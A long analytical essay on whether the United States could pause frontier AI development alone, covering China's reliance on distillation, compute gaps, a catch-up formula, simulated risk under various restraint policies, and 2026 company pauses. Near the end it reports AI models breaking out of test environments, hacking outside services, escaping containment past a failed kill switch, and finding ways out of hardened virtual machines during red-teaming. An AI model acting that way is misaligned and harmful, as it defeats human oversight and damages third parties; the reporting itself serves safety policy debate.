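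Chan concludes that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, and notes that American researchers recognise published Chinese work as innovative. By one count, up to half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. This is strong evidence that China could continue to improve its models during an American pause. It is weaker evidence of how quickly it would do so, because finding a cheaper way to run a known kind of model may be easier than discovering a new kind.

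Compute limits research too, because testing ideas requires it. In the AI Futures Project's model, adding a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold because they have to share the same compute. On that assumption, China could not make up for its shortage of chips even if it had two to four times as much talent as the United States. The exact figure is speculative, but American companies spend heavily on compute for experiments, which suggests that compute does limit research.

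### How large the compute gap is

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

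The estimate for Horinger combines estimates of Huawei's chip sales with the amount of electricity the site's computers could use, calculated from the cooling units visible in satellite photographs. It puts the site at about 105,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2 if the estimate for that site is correct. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

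Chip production is even more lopsided. Anthropic's paper cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reaches a similar figure, with Nvidia producing roughly 25 times as much as Huawei. Huawei's chips are less powerful, and it makes far fewer of them. Its main limit at present is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

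But these figures overstate the gap between the two countries. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and China also gets chips from companies other than Huawei. Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, and about half of those came from Huawei. Chinese companies also have chips from earlier years and can rent more abroad. Freedom Frequency puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. The AI Futures Project estimated a fivefold gap in 2024, with 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

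### Why less compute means a lag of months

Even with a fivefold gap in compute, a follower can be only half a year behind, partly because companies train the models and America's compute is spread across many of them. Google, probably the best supplied, had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute in the AI Futures Project's estimate and did not use it all for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. China could narrow the gap between the leading projects by putting more of its chips into a single project.

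A company also needs only part of its compute to train its best model, and it uses the rest to run experiments and serve customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A Chinese company can therefore produce a competitive model while struggling to serve as many users or test as many ideas as its American rivals.

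DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure is a misleading measure of its costs because it covers only the computing for one training run of V3. The hardware behind all of the company's work cost closer to $1.6 billion, according to an outside estimate cited by the AI Futures Project.

Copying then reduces the number of experiments a follower needs. The leader has to test the ideas that fail as well as the one that works, while the follower can start with the one that works. This saving lasts only as long as the leader keeps finding new ideas that work.

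Growth matters too. Suppose both countries double their compute every T months, and the leader has R times as much. The follower will have as much as the leader has now after

T × log₂(R) months.

If compute doubles every six months, a rate assumed for illustration, a fivefold gap would take about 14 months to close and a sevenfold gap about 17. Those waits are much shorter than the ratios might suggest, but longer than the actual lag of about seven months behind the true frontier. Part of the difference is that the calculation leaves out the steady fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Concentration, efficient engineering and copying could account for the rest, but we can't tell from the lag alone how much each contributes.

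### What would measure the share due to diffusion

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, and Gan's 81 per cent applies only to a scenario. The most direct test of distillation would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. According to CNAS, outsiders cannot do this because they would need the original model, the company's private training data and the distilled data, and a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has found gains on particular benchmarks for some publicly available distilled models, but these gains may not carry over to the largest models.

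Even that experiment would leave out papers, hiring and theft. To estimate the whole share, analysts would also need records from inside the companies. They could use research logs to learn which ideas came from American work, how long engineers took to reproduce them, and how many experiments the engineers avoided by using them. Former employees could provide some of this in interviews, though they may not know or admit where an idea came from.

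Models that the leader keeps private offer another way to test how much followers rely on access to outputs. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners, so Chinese companies had little opportunity to distil it. If they took much longer to match Mythos than to match equally advanced public models, that would suggest access to outputs matters a great deal. A single model would be weak evidence, though, and Mythos may have been harder to match for other reasons.

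A larger test may have begun in November 2026, when the US government and American AI companies moved to restrict smuggled chips, rented chips and access to model outputs all at once (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, analysts will have trouble separating the effect of losing outputs, which reduces diffusion, from the effect of losing chips, which also slows China's own research. The restrictions will also take time to show an effect, because Chinese models released in the next few months may have been trained with data and chips obtained earlier.

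## How long a country could pause alone before being overtaken

A country that stopped improving its AI could usually stay ahead for at least as many months as it was leading by when it stopped, and for longer if its rival had relied on copying. How much longer depends mainly on what share of the rival's progress comes from diffusion. Gan derives a formula for this relationship using little more than school algebra.

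### The catch-up formula

In symbols, Gan's equation for the follower's speed, in points of ability a month, is

a + δG.

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the gap and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by borrowing. Once the leader halts, every point the follower gains comes off the gap. Another way to write the same speed is

δ × (G + a/δ).

The quantity in brackets is the gap plus a constant, so it falls exactly as fast as the gap does. It therefore loses a fraction δ of itself every month, like compound interest in reverse. If the gap at the halt is G₀, the quantity in brackets after t months is

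(G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt).

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero, which leaves only a/δ in the brackets. Setting the expression equal to a/δ, and then dividing both sides by a/δ, gives

(1 + u) × e^(−δt) = 1, where u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of borrowing to own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time T in months:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was the gap divided by its speed, or G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

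catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

The ratio depends only on u. It approaches 1 as borrowing approaches zero and rises without limit as a country's own research becomes less important. The table applies the ratio to lags of four, seven and ten months, which cover the likely range of China's lag behind the true frontier.

| Share of progress from diffusion at the halt | u | Catch-up time, 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
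|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months | 10.0 months |
| Half | 1 | 5.5 months | 9.7 months | 13.9 months |
| 80 per cent | 4 | 8.0 months | 14.1 months | 20.1 months |

A follower that borrows most of its progress takes much longer to catch up after the leader halts. Suppose both countries gain one point a month, the follower is seven points behind, and 80 per cent of its progress is borrowed. The follower gains 4.8 points in the first seven months after the halt. The remaining 2.2 points take another seven months, because there is less and less to borrow and the follower's own research adds only 0.2 points a month.

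### Where the twelve months comes from

The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time in Gan's example come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The forecasters put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They reasoned that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, but they did not show how they calculated the one-year estimate.

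A joint American and British government assessment independently supports the six-month lag. It put Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in hacking ability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The twelve-month catch-up time has no comparable support, because no leader has ever halted development.

In the formula, a catch-up time of twice the lag requires u to be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress. Gan's 81 per cent comes from a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time. The diffusion share is sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simple formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month one.

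The 81 per cent therefore can't count as evidence for the 12 months, because it is the same judgement in another form.

In the fuller version, the follower's own research speeds up for two reasons. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so more chips alone double research speed every year. Better models also make research more productive. Gan assumes productivity rises tenfold between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

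In this version, the leader halts when it reaches the first of those milestones, which the AI Futures Project's members define as fully automated software engineering. Their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. Their estimate that catching up would take a year, however, is based on how China makes progress now. If China depends less on American work by the time of the halt, it will catch up in less time.

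Being overtaken here means only that the follower passes the point where the leader stopped, and the leader may still win the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing and overtakes it. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because it restarts with much more compute and does research far faster. A long pause would be more dangerous if a temporary lead let the follower do lasting harm, for example by attacking the leader's computer systems.

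### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down but keeps moving can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves fast enough. Suppose it gains a steady v points a month. The gap then changes by v − a − δG points a month and moves towards the level at which the terms cancel out:

(v − a) / δ.

If v is at least as large as a, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes the leader, because it can borrow less as it gets closer and its own research is no faster than the leader's. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

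The margin still shrinks whenever the leader moves more slowly than the follower does at the start. In the earlier example, the follower gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from borrowing. If the leader slows from one point a month to half a point, the gap falls from seven points towards 2.6. After a year at that pace, the leader could halt for ten months before the follower caught up, down from 14 at the start. In the long run it could halt for only eight. If the leader slows to a tenth of a point a month, the follower overtakes it after 19 months.

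In Gan's fuller version, a leader at full speed uses 50 per cent of its compute for research that makes models stronger. The threshold for keeping its lead indefinitely is only 0.86 per cent. If the leader uses 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But a leader very close to the threshold has almost no time to respond if something goes wrong.

The low threshold depends heavily on the follower being weak at its own research. In this example, at equal ability and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Because speed rises only with the square root of compute, the leader can match that speed with about 1.7 per cent of its normal research compute. If the follower's own research ran at 42 per cent of the leader's speed, the leader would need about 18 per cent of its normal research compute (about 9 per cent of its total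 compute), roughly ten times as much.

### Testing the estimate against compute

The assumption that the follower's own research is weak is also the most doubtful part of the twelve-month estimate. Gan calculates that this research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. China has roughly a fifth to a seventh as much compute as the United States, so the estimate implies that China uses only about a tenth of its compute effectively.

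Some of that discount is reasonable, because China's compute is less concentrated in leading projects and its companies have less experience of finding new approaches. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that switching from fast following to leading would be difficult and expensive for China, and would take a while even if America fully paused. The post doesn't estimate how long, but its argument is a reason to expect Chinese research to slow once there is no leader to follow.

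Without the discount, China would catch up sooner. Under the square-root rule, a country with a fifth to a seventh of the leader's compute does research at 38 to 45 per cent of the leader's speed. In a case Gan ran with 42 per cent and the same six-month lag, diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's progress, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. In another case, where the follower's own research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, catching up takes 9.1 months.

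A follower with the leader's compute and no diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months, even though it starts six months behind. It would move faster because it has today's larger and still growing amount of compute, while the leader made the same progress with the smaller amount it had at the time. China is far from having equal compute, so this case would much better fit a race between two American companies in which only one paused.

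Epoch AI suggests that distillation could let a company come close to the frontier with several times less compute, though it describes the evidence as patchy. It doubts that distillation or any other kind of copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Under Gan's square-root rule, ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast. If copying is worth less than a tenfold increase in compute, it supplies less than about 68 per cent of the follower's progress, and a follower seven months behind would take at most just under 12 months to catch up. To supply 81 per cent, copying would have to be worth about 29 times as much compute. The conversion is crude, because Epoch AI mostly estimates the compute needed to build a model of a given ability, while the rule is about the speed of research. Even so, it suggests that 81 per cent is too high.

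### Whether copying fades

The formula also depends on how copying works. Gan assumes that borrowing shrinks along with the gap, so it slows as soon as the follower starts to catch up. The follower may instead reproduce each advance a fixed number of months after the leader makes it.

If so, a leader that paused while seven months ahead would leave seven months of advances to copy. A follower copying at its usual speed would catch up in seven months, even if it had no ideas of its own. It would then stall unless it did its own research, in which case it would overtake the leader.

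Epoch AI's examples of copying partly fit the idea of a queue. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Even a company that knew exactly how to copy an advance might need three months for a new training run. These delays depend little on the size of the remaining gap, but two examples are too few to show that copying generally works this way.

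In another rough check from July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on Epoch's index, then extended the trends to predict when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. The trend for Moonshot alone gave late December, 8.6 months after Mythos's release, and the trend for all the leading Chinese models gave a lag of 11 months.

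Those waits are roughly twice the lag, as in Gan's example, but this is weak evidence. American companies did not pause after Mythos, so Chinese companies had newer work to borrow from, and Mythos was an unusually large step forward. The forecast may also have overestimated the wait. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 in October, and scaling01 had put the earlier Fable 5 about level with Mythos. If the indices agree, the wait was about six and a half months.

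The newsletter mtslive suggests in *America First* that an American slowdown might slow everyone, though it admits that the argument is speculative. It cites a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech that distillation from Claude accounts for 15 per cent of Kimi K3's outsized benchmark gains. That guess covers only the unusual part of one model's results, so it doesn't show how much of all Chinese progress comes from diffusion.

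### What could shorten or lengthen a pause

The AI Futures Project says that a leading country that paused would lose its advantage at once if its best model were stolen, and that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government.

Stolen methods can keep helping the follower as the gap closes, because they make its own later research more productive. In the example with a seven-month lag and 80 per cent borrowing, if stolen methods doubled the pace of the follower's own research from 0.2 to 0.4 points a month, the catch-up time would fall from 14.1 months to 9.6. The follower would also move ahead twice as fast after catching up.

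AI could speed up the follower's research too. If own research grows at a rate g a month, the catch-up time becomes

ln(1 + (g + δ)G₀/a) / (g + δ).

In the same example, the follower catches up in 11.3 months if its research doubles every year, 9.6 months if it doubles every six months, and 7.4 months if it doubles every three months. Gan's fuller version already includes some acceleration, but most of it comes from growth in compute. Better models make the follower's research only about 14 per cent more productive by the time the follower reaches the frozen frontier.

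AI might help much more than that, though Epoch AI expects the largest gains to go to companies with enough compute to run many copies of their best models. That normally favours the United States. During a pause, American companies would not use this advantage to build stronger models, while Chinese companies could still use whatever advantage they had.

A leader that waits until the systems are more dangerous may have less time to pause before the other country catches up. When both countries in Gan's simulation race at full speed, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9 months.

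Followers would also adapt. Gan assumes that the follower's research programme would not respond to the halt, but a company with less to copy would have reason to do more of its own research. As Beren points out, DeepSeek has already trained a reasoning model purely by reinforcement learning, without starting from worked examples, although this was less efficient. Interconnected expects Chinese data suppliers to meet any demand for training material. These arguments apply to distillation, but less to the question of how China would replace the new ideas it gets from American research.

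Keeping the best models private could make the pause longer. Suppose 1.5 of the seven points in the example come from models the leader has never released, and the follower can borrow only from released ones. The follower would match the released models after 11 months, then need another seven and a half months to cover the last 1.5 points without borrowing. That totals 18.6 months if nothing leaks, but a leak is likely if American security is as poor as the AI Futures Project believes.

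A country with a seven-month lead could reasonably plan on seven to 12 months of pausing alone before being overtaken. The lower figure applies if the follower copies the leader's advances one after another at a steady pace, or if the follower's own research speeds up quickly. The upper figure requires diffusion to supply about two-thirds of the follower's progress and to fade as Gan assumes.

A government could not safely pause for the whole time it would take a rival to catch up. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if China comes close to taking the lead, but American officials would first have to notice that China was close. If they could see only the models that Chinese companies had released, they might notice a month or two late, and American companies would then need time to start training again.

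## What restraint by one country would achieve

A country with a seven-month lead could pause for seven to 12 months, or it could choose milder restraint that uses up only days or weeks of that lead. The benefit depends on how much extra time researchers get and what they do with it.

### What each form of restraint costs

Rules on testing and reporting cost the least. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and warn the government if so. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that such testing would cost about $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time and delay would bring the total to about 1 per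 cent of training costs. Outside audits and chips that report their location, which are likely to be demanded next, might add another 1 per cent. A tenfold American advantage in compute would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

If compute doubles every six months, a 2 per cent cost sets a developer back by 6 × log₂(1.02) months, or about five days. The setback stays at five days as long as the percentage stays the same. Alexander's tenfold figure, from 2025, is higher than other analysts' estimates of five to seven times, but the five-day estimate does not depend on it.

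Stricter safeguards use more compute. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the model activity it covers. If everything a company did with its compute required that much more, the company would fall behind by about a month and a half.

A licence makes a developer wait for permission. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something close to licensing, in which outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. How much a licence slows a developer depends on when it is required. If a developer needs one only to release a model, research can continue during the review, and followers have to wait longer for a model to copy. If it needs one to start training, a slow review amounts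 to a pause. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Limits on compute would slow research more directly. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require frontier companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research. That leaves 5 per cent for making models stronger, a tenth of what Gan assumes for a company at full speed. Under Gan's square-root rule, a tenth of the compute gives about a third of full speed. The forecasters also expect safety research to improve capabilities by as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, raising the figure to about 45 per cent of full speed.

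Auditors with the same access as employees would check that the customer share was used to serve customers. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since both would let them use the customer share for research. Safety research is harder to check because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then be spending its own resources on work that its competitors could also use.

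The group has two further proposals. One would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The other would cap the risk each company may run, perhaps at a 1 per cent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. The forecasters think a well-run risk cap would be the best system, but they worry that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. They also admit that 1 per cent is enormously high; American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

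A full pause is the simplest measure to enforce. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies would use all their compute to serve customers until the government was ready to run one of the other systems.

### The case for acting alone

An American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason to start with the United States. mtslive suggests that American action might be nearly as effective as global action and much faster.

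"Nearly as effective" is probably too strong. If at most about two-thirds of China's progress comes from diffusion, China's own research would keep it moving at about a third or more of its current speed.

mtslive also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally, which would preserve their lead. But this would do little to prevent a loss of control inside the companies. Anthropic's policy identifies systems used extensively within AI companies as the most likely near-term source of sabotage, because they could interfere with the training of their successors.

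Slowing down could leave a country with a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI. If American companies race to that level with their current weak security, China may steal the AI almost immediately, whereas slowing down would give the companies time to improve security first. The AI Futures Project presents this larger lead only as a possibility, and it depends on security improving quickly enough.

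Alexander argues that SB 53 would help keep out spies as well as rogue AI, because it requires companies to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

A government can also regulate its own companies without waiting for another country to agree. *AI 2040*, an earlier plan by the AI Futures Project, put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation. The group now thinks the reverse order may be better. Domestic rules would give officials and auditors experience they could use in an agreement, and China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI development to be safe. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

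Domestic rules would also deal with competition between American companies, which are each other's closest rivals. If the law slowed them all together, none would have to worry about another using its pause to get ahead. That would remove much of the pressure that employees described in *Pacing the Frontier*, though not the pressure from China.

### What an early pause uses up

In a May 2025 comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI* (Sharpe, 2025), Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, set out the main argument against one country pausing early and alone. The closer the race is when the most dangerous systems arrive, the less time the leader has for safety work. An American slowdown without an agreement would shrink the American lead and leave less time to pause at that point. A government in a close race would also need to be more convinced of the danger before restraining its companies.

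Shulman supports international agreements, but compares a pause by one country to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. A small reduction that preserves a deterrent can be a useful gesture of good faith, but giving up most of an AI lead is a much greater sacrifice. Shulman therefore wants campaigners to consider what happens if they win a national pause but never get an international agreement.

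A forum user called Larks replied that a lone pause might not reduce the time available for safety, for three possible reasons. The other country might gain such a large lead that it could be more careful, it might feel less pressure and pause too, or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Larks suggested imagining how good a credible Chinese pause would be, then asking how many of those benefits an American pause would bring. Shulman thought the first two outcomes less likely and saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to narrow anyway and most of the slowing to come early, when it does less good.

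Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and spends a year at half speed, which delays its own progress by six months. If the follower does all its own research, the longest pause the leader could take afterwards falls from seven months to one, so the leader gains six months early and loses six later. If the follower borrows 80 per cent of its progress, that pause falls from 14 months to ten, so the leader loses only four months later. Copying therefore reduces how much later pause time the leader loses through early restraint, but the leader is still worse off if a late month is worth more than one and a half early ones.

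The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down for a month is much more valuable late in AI development, when the risk is higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. Its members disagree about slowing down sharply now. Some think it would clearly be good, while others expect it to make no difference or help slightly. They all favour trying moderate limits now and imposing strict ones once AI can fully automate software engineering.

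Waiting is also risky because a government might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until companies had passed more dangerous ones. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, argued in reply to Sharpe that trying to time a pause perfectly is unrealistic and makes it harder to build support.

### How the options compare in a simulation

Gan tested several forms of restraint in a simulation that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from start to end in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that its systems cause a catastrophe. Both numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If a follower races too, the combined risk is 80 per cent.

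In the simulation, half of the leader's risk at full speed comes from using powerful systems and half from training stronger ones. Safety research reduces both. Gan sets the productivity of this research so that an extra 12 months at the normal effort cuts the leader's risk from 75 to 40 per cent, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a regime that caps risk. Because the simulation assumes that extra time for safety research helps, its results cannot be evidence that it does. They are more useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions.

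The table gives Gan's results when the leader acts alone and the follower races. The margin is the shortest catch-up time at any point, starting from 12 months. The follower's share is its contribution to the risk in the previous column, in percentage points.

| Leader's policy | Smallest margin | Risk if the first finisher ends all danger | Follower's share | Risk if the follower's danger continues |
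|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% | 13 | 99% |
| Full-speed research, 25% of compute on safety | 9.9 months | 57% | 16 | 99% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 31 | 86% |
| 0.85% on research, 25% on safety | None | 67% | 64 | 67% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | None | 29% | 10 | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | None | 71% | 18 | 96% |
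| Only older models used for AI research | 3.9 months | 87% | 36 | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% | 47 | 99% |

If one country pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research during the pause, the risk falls to 29 per cent. Moving its research compute into safety makes safety knowledge grow about 2.2 times as fast as normal. In Gan's equations, a year of this divides the later danger from the leader's systems, at any given capability and speed, by about nine. A seven-month pause divides it by less than four, so the result depends heavily on how long the country can keep up the pause.

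In the simulation, the risk falls only to 71 per cent if companies give all their compute to customers during the pause, because most of the pause's benefit comes from safety research. The simplest pause proposed by the AI Futures Project is close to this, though the project recognises that adding safety research would be better but harder to enforce.

A mutual 12-month pause lowers the risk to 27 per cent, only two points below the lone pause. But a mutual pause can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader. If both countries comply, the risk falls to 7 per cent after 24 months, 2.3 per cent after 36 and 1.5 per cent after 48. In this model, then, an agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that domestic limits could provide at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.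 This does not independently support Gan's result, because the simulation's 12-month limit comes from the same group.

The 29 per cent risk figure also doesn't account for the leader losing its lead. The follower has caught up by the end of the pause, so the leader has no time to spare if anything goes wrong. The 5 per cent research limit, which closely matches the AI Futures Project's proposal, reduces the risk to 41 per cent and always leaves the leader a margin of at least four and a half months. A country that valued its lead could reasonably prefer this limit to a pause, even though the pause carries a lower risk.

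Going even slower can increase the danger. If the leader puts 0.85 per cent of its compute into research, it takes 47 months to finish, and the risk rises to 67 per cent, nearly all of it from the follower. In Gan's model, the best choice for a leader with no foreign rival would be to put 0.06 per cent into research, with a risk of 6 per cent. With a rival, that policy would let the follower overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

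### Why a risk ceiling can backfire

A monthly risk ceiling slows the leader just enough to keep its own risk below a fixed level each month. This lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent if there is no follower, but raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 per cent if a follower is racing.

The ceiling mostly slows the leader near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. The follower has no ceiling, so it draws close to the leader while both have highly capable systems. Its safety research is half as productive as the leader's at full speed, and its contribution to the risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Allowing only older models for AI research causes the same problem to a lesser degree, with a total risk of 87 per cent.

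This result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for risk caps, which it favours partly because they slow development late. Some of the disagreement comes from Gan's assumptions. Gan assumes that the productivity of safety research stays constant, while the forecasters expect it to rise as AI gets stronger. Gan also assumes that all danger ends when the first country finishes, which makes a delay just before the finish especially harmful. The AI Futures Project would also relax the cap if China accelerated, while the ceiling in the simulation does not respond to the follower. The 97 per cent figure is a good reason to avoid a ceiling that does not adjust to foreign rivals, but a weaker objection to risk caps in general.

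The risks also depend on the starting assumptions. If racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent risk from the leader's systems instead of 75 per cent, the combined risk in a race is 28 per cent. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the risk is 87 per cent with racing, 49 per cent with the best lone pause, 26 per cent with a mutual pause of 24 months, and 10 per cent with a mutual pause of 36 months. A longer, mutual pause therefore has a larger advantage when progress is slower.

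In the slower case, a country pausing alone does best to start almost 15 months into the simulation, which supports Shulman's advice to save the lead for later. In the faster case, it does best to pause at the start. But both simulations start at a milestone that AI has not yet reached, so they don't show whether a country should pause today.

### If the follower's danger continues

All of Gan's lower figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI, for example by using its own to defend against the other's. This is a strong assumption, because the winner might be unable to protect itself from a foreign system that escaped control, and trying to shut down the other country's programme could start a war.

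If the follower also continues until it finishes, the risk is 99 per cent with racing and 94 per cent with a 12-month unilateral pause. A 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79 per cent risk, compared with 7 per cent under the first assumption. The follower still has to develop the most dangerous systems after the pause, and it has learned less about safety.

If the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk after a 12-month lone pause falls from 94 to 47 per cent. Sharing safety knowledge without slowing down reduces the risk much less, and leaves it at 94 per cent in a race. A large reduction requires the leader to spend time on safety research and the follower to use the results.

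If the United States made its AI companies publish their safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, they could help make Chinese systems safer before the two governments agreed on anything. The domestic version of the proposal would not require companies to publish all their AI research, because that would also help China improve its capabilities. Chinese companies would still have to choose to apply the safety work, and some of it might also make their models more capable.

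### What companies did in 2026

No country has paused frontier AI, but OpenAI briefly did. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because early tests suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. In August OpenAI reported that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

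Anthropic did not follow, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it saw no need for a pause if it kept to the safeguards in its own 186-page report. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement looked difficult.

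On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests.

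OpenAI used the interruption to make training safer. It moved training offline and had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. So even a pause of a few weeks can be useful if a company has a specific safety problem to work on.

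The pauses are much weaker evidence about competition. In late October, GPT-6 Astra scored below Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the pauses contributed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Each pause lasted two weeks or less, and other American companies kept working, so Chinese developers still had new models to learn from.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe, argues that companies' owners and employees would suffer in a catastrophe too, so companies may be racing because they disagree about the risk. The different decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic fit that explanation. If Barnett is right, clear evidence of danger might persuade companies to slow down without a treaty. But companies that agree about the danger can still want the profits and influence of being first.

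Anthropic has become less willing to promise to stop alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

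The July version of the policy argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

The company still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to pausing in a close race with a careless competitor.

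## What an agreement would have to limit

An agreement can gain more time than a unilateral pause only if it restrains everyone who might catch up. Negotiators would have to settle who signs first, what to limit and how strictly, how long the limits last, and how they end.

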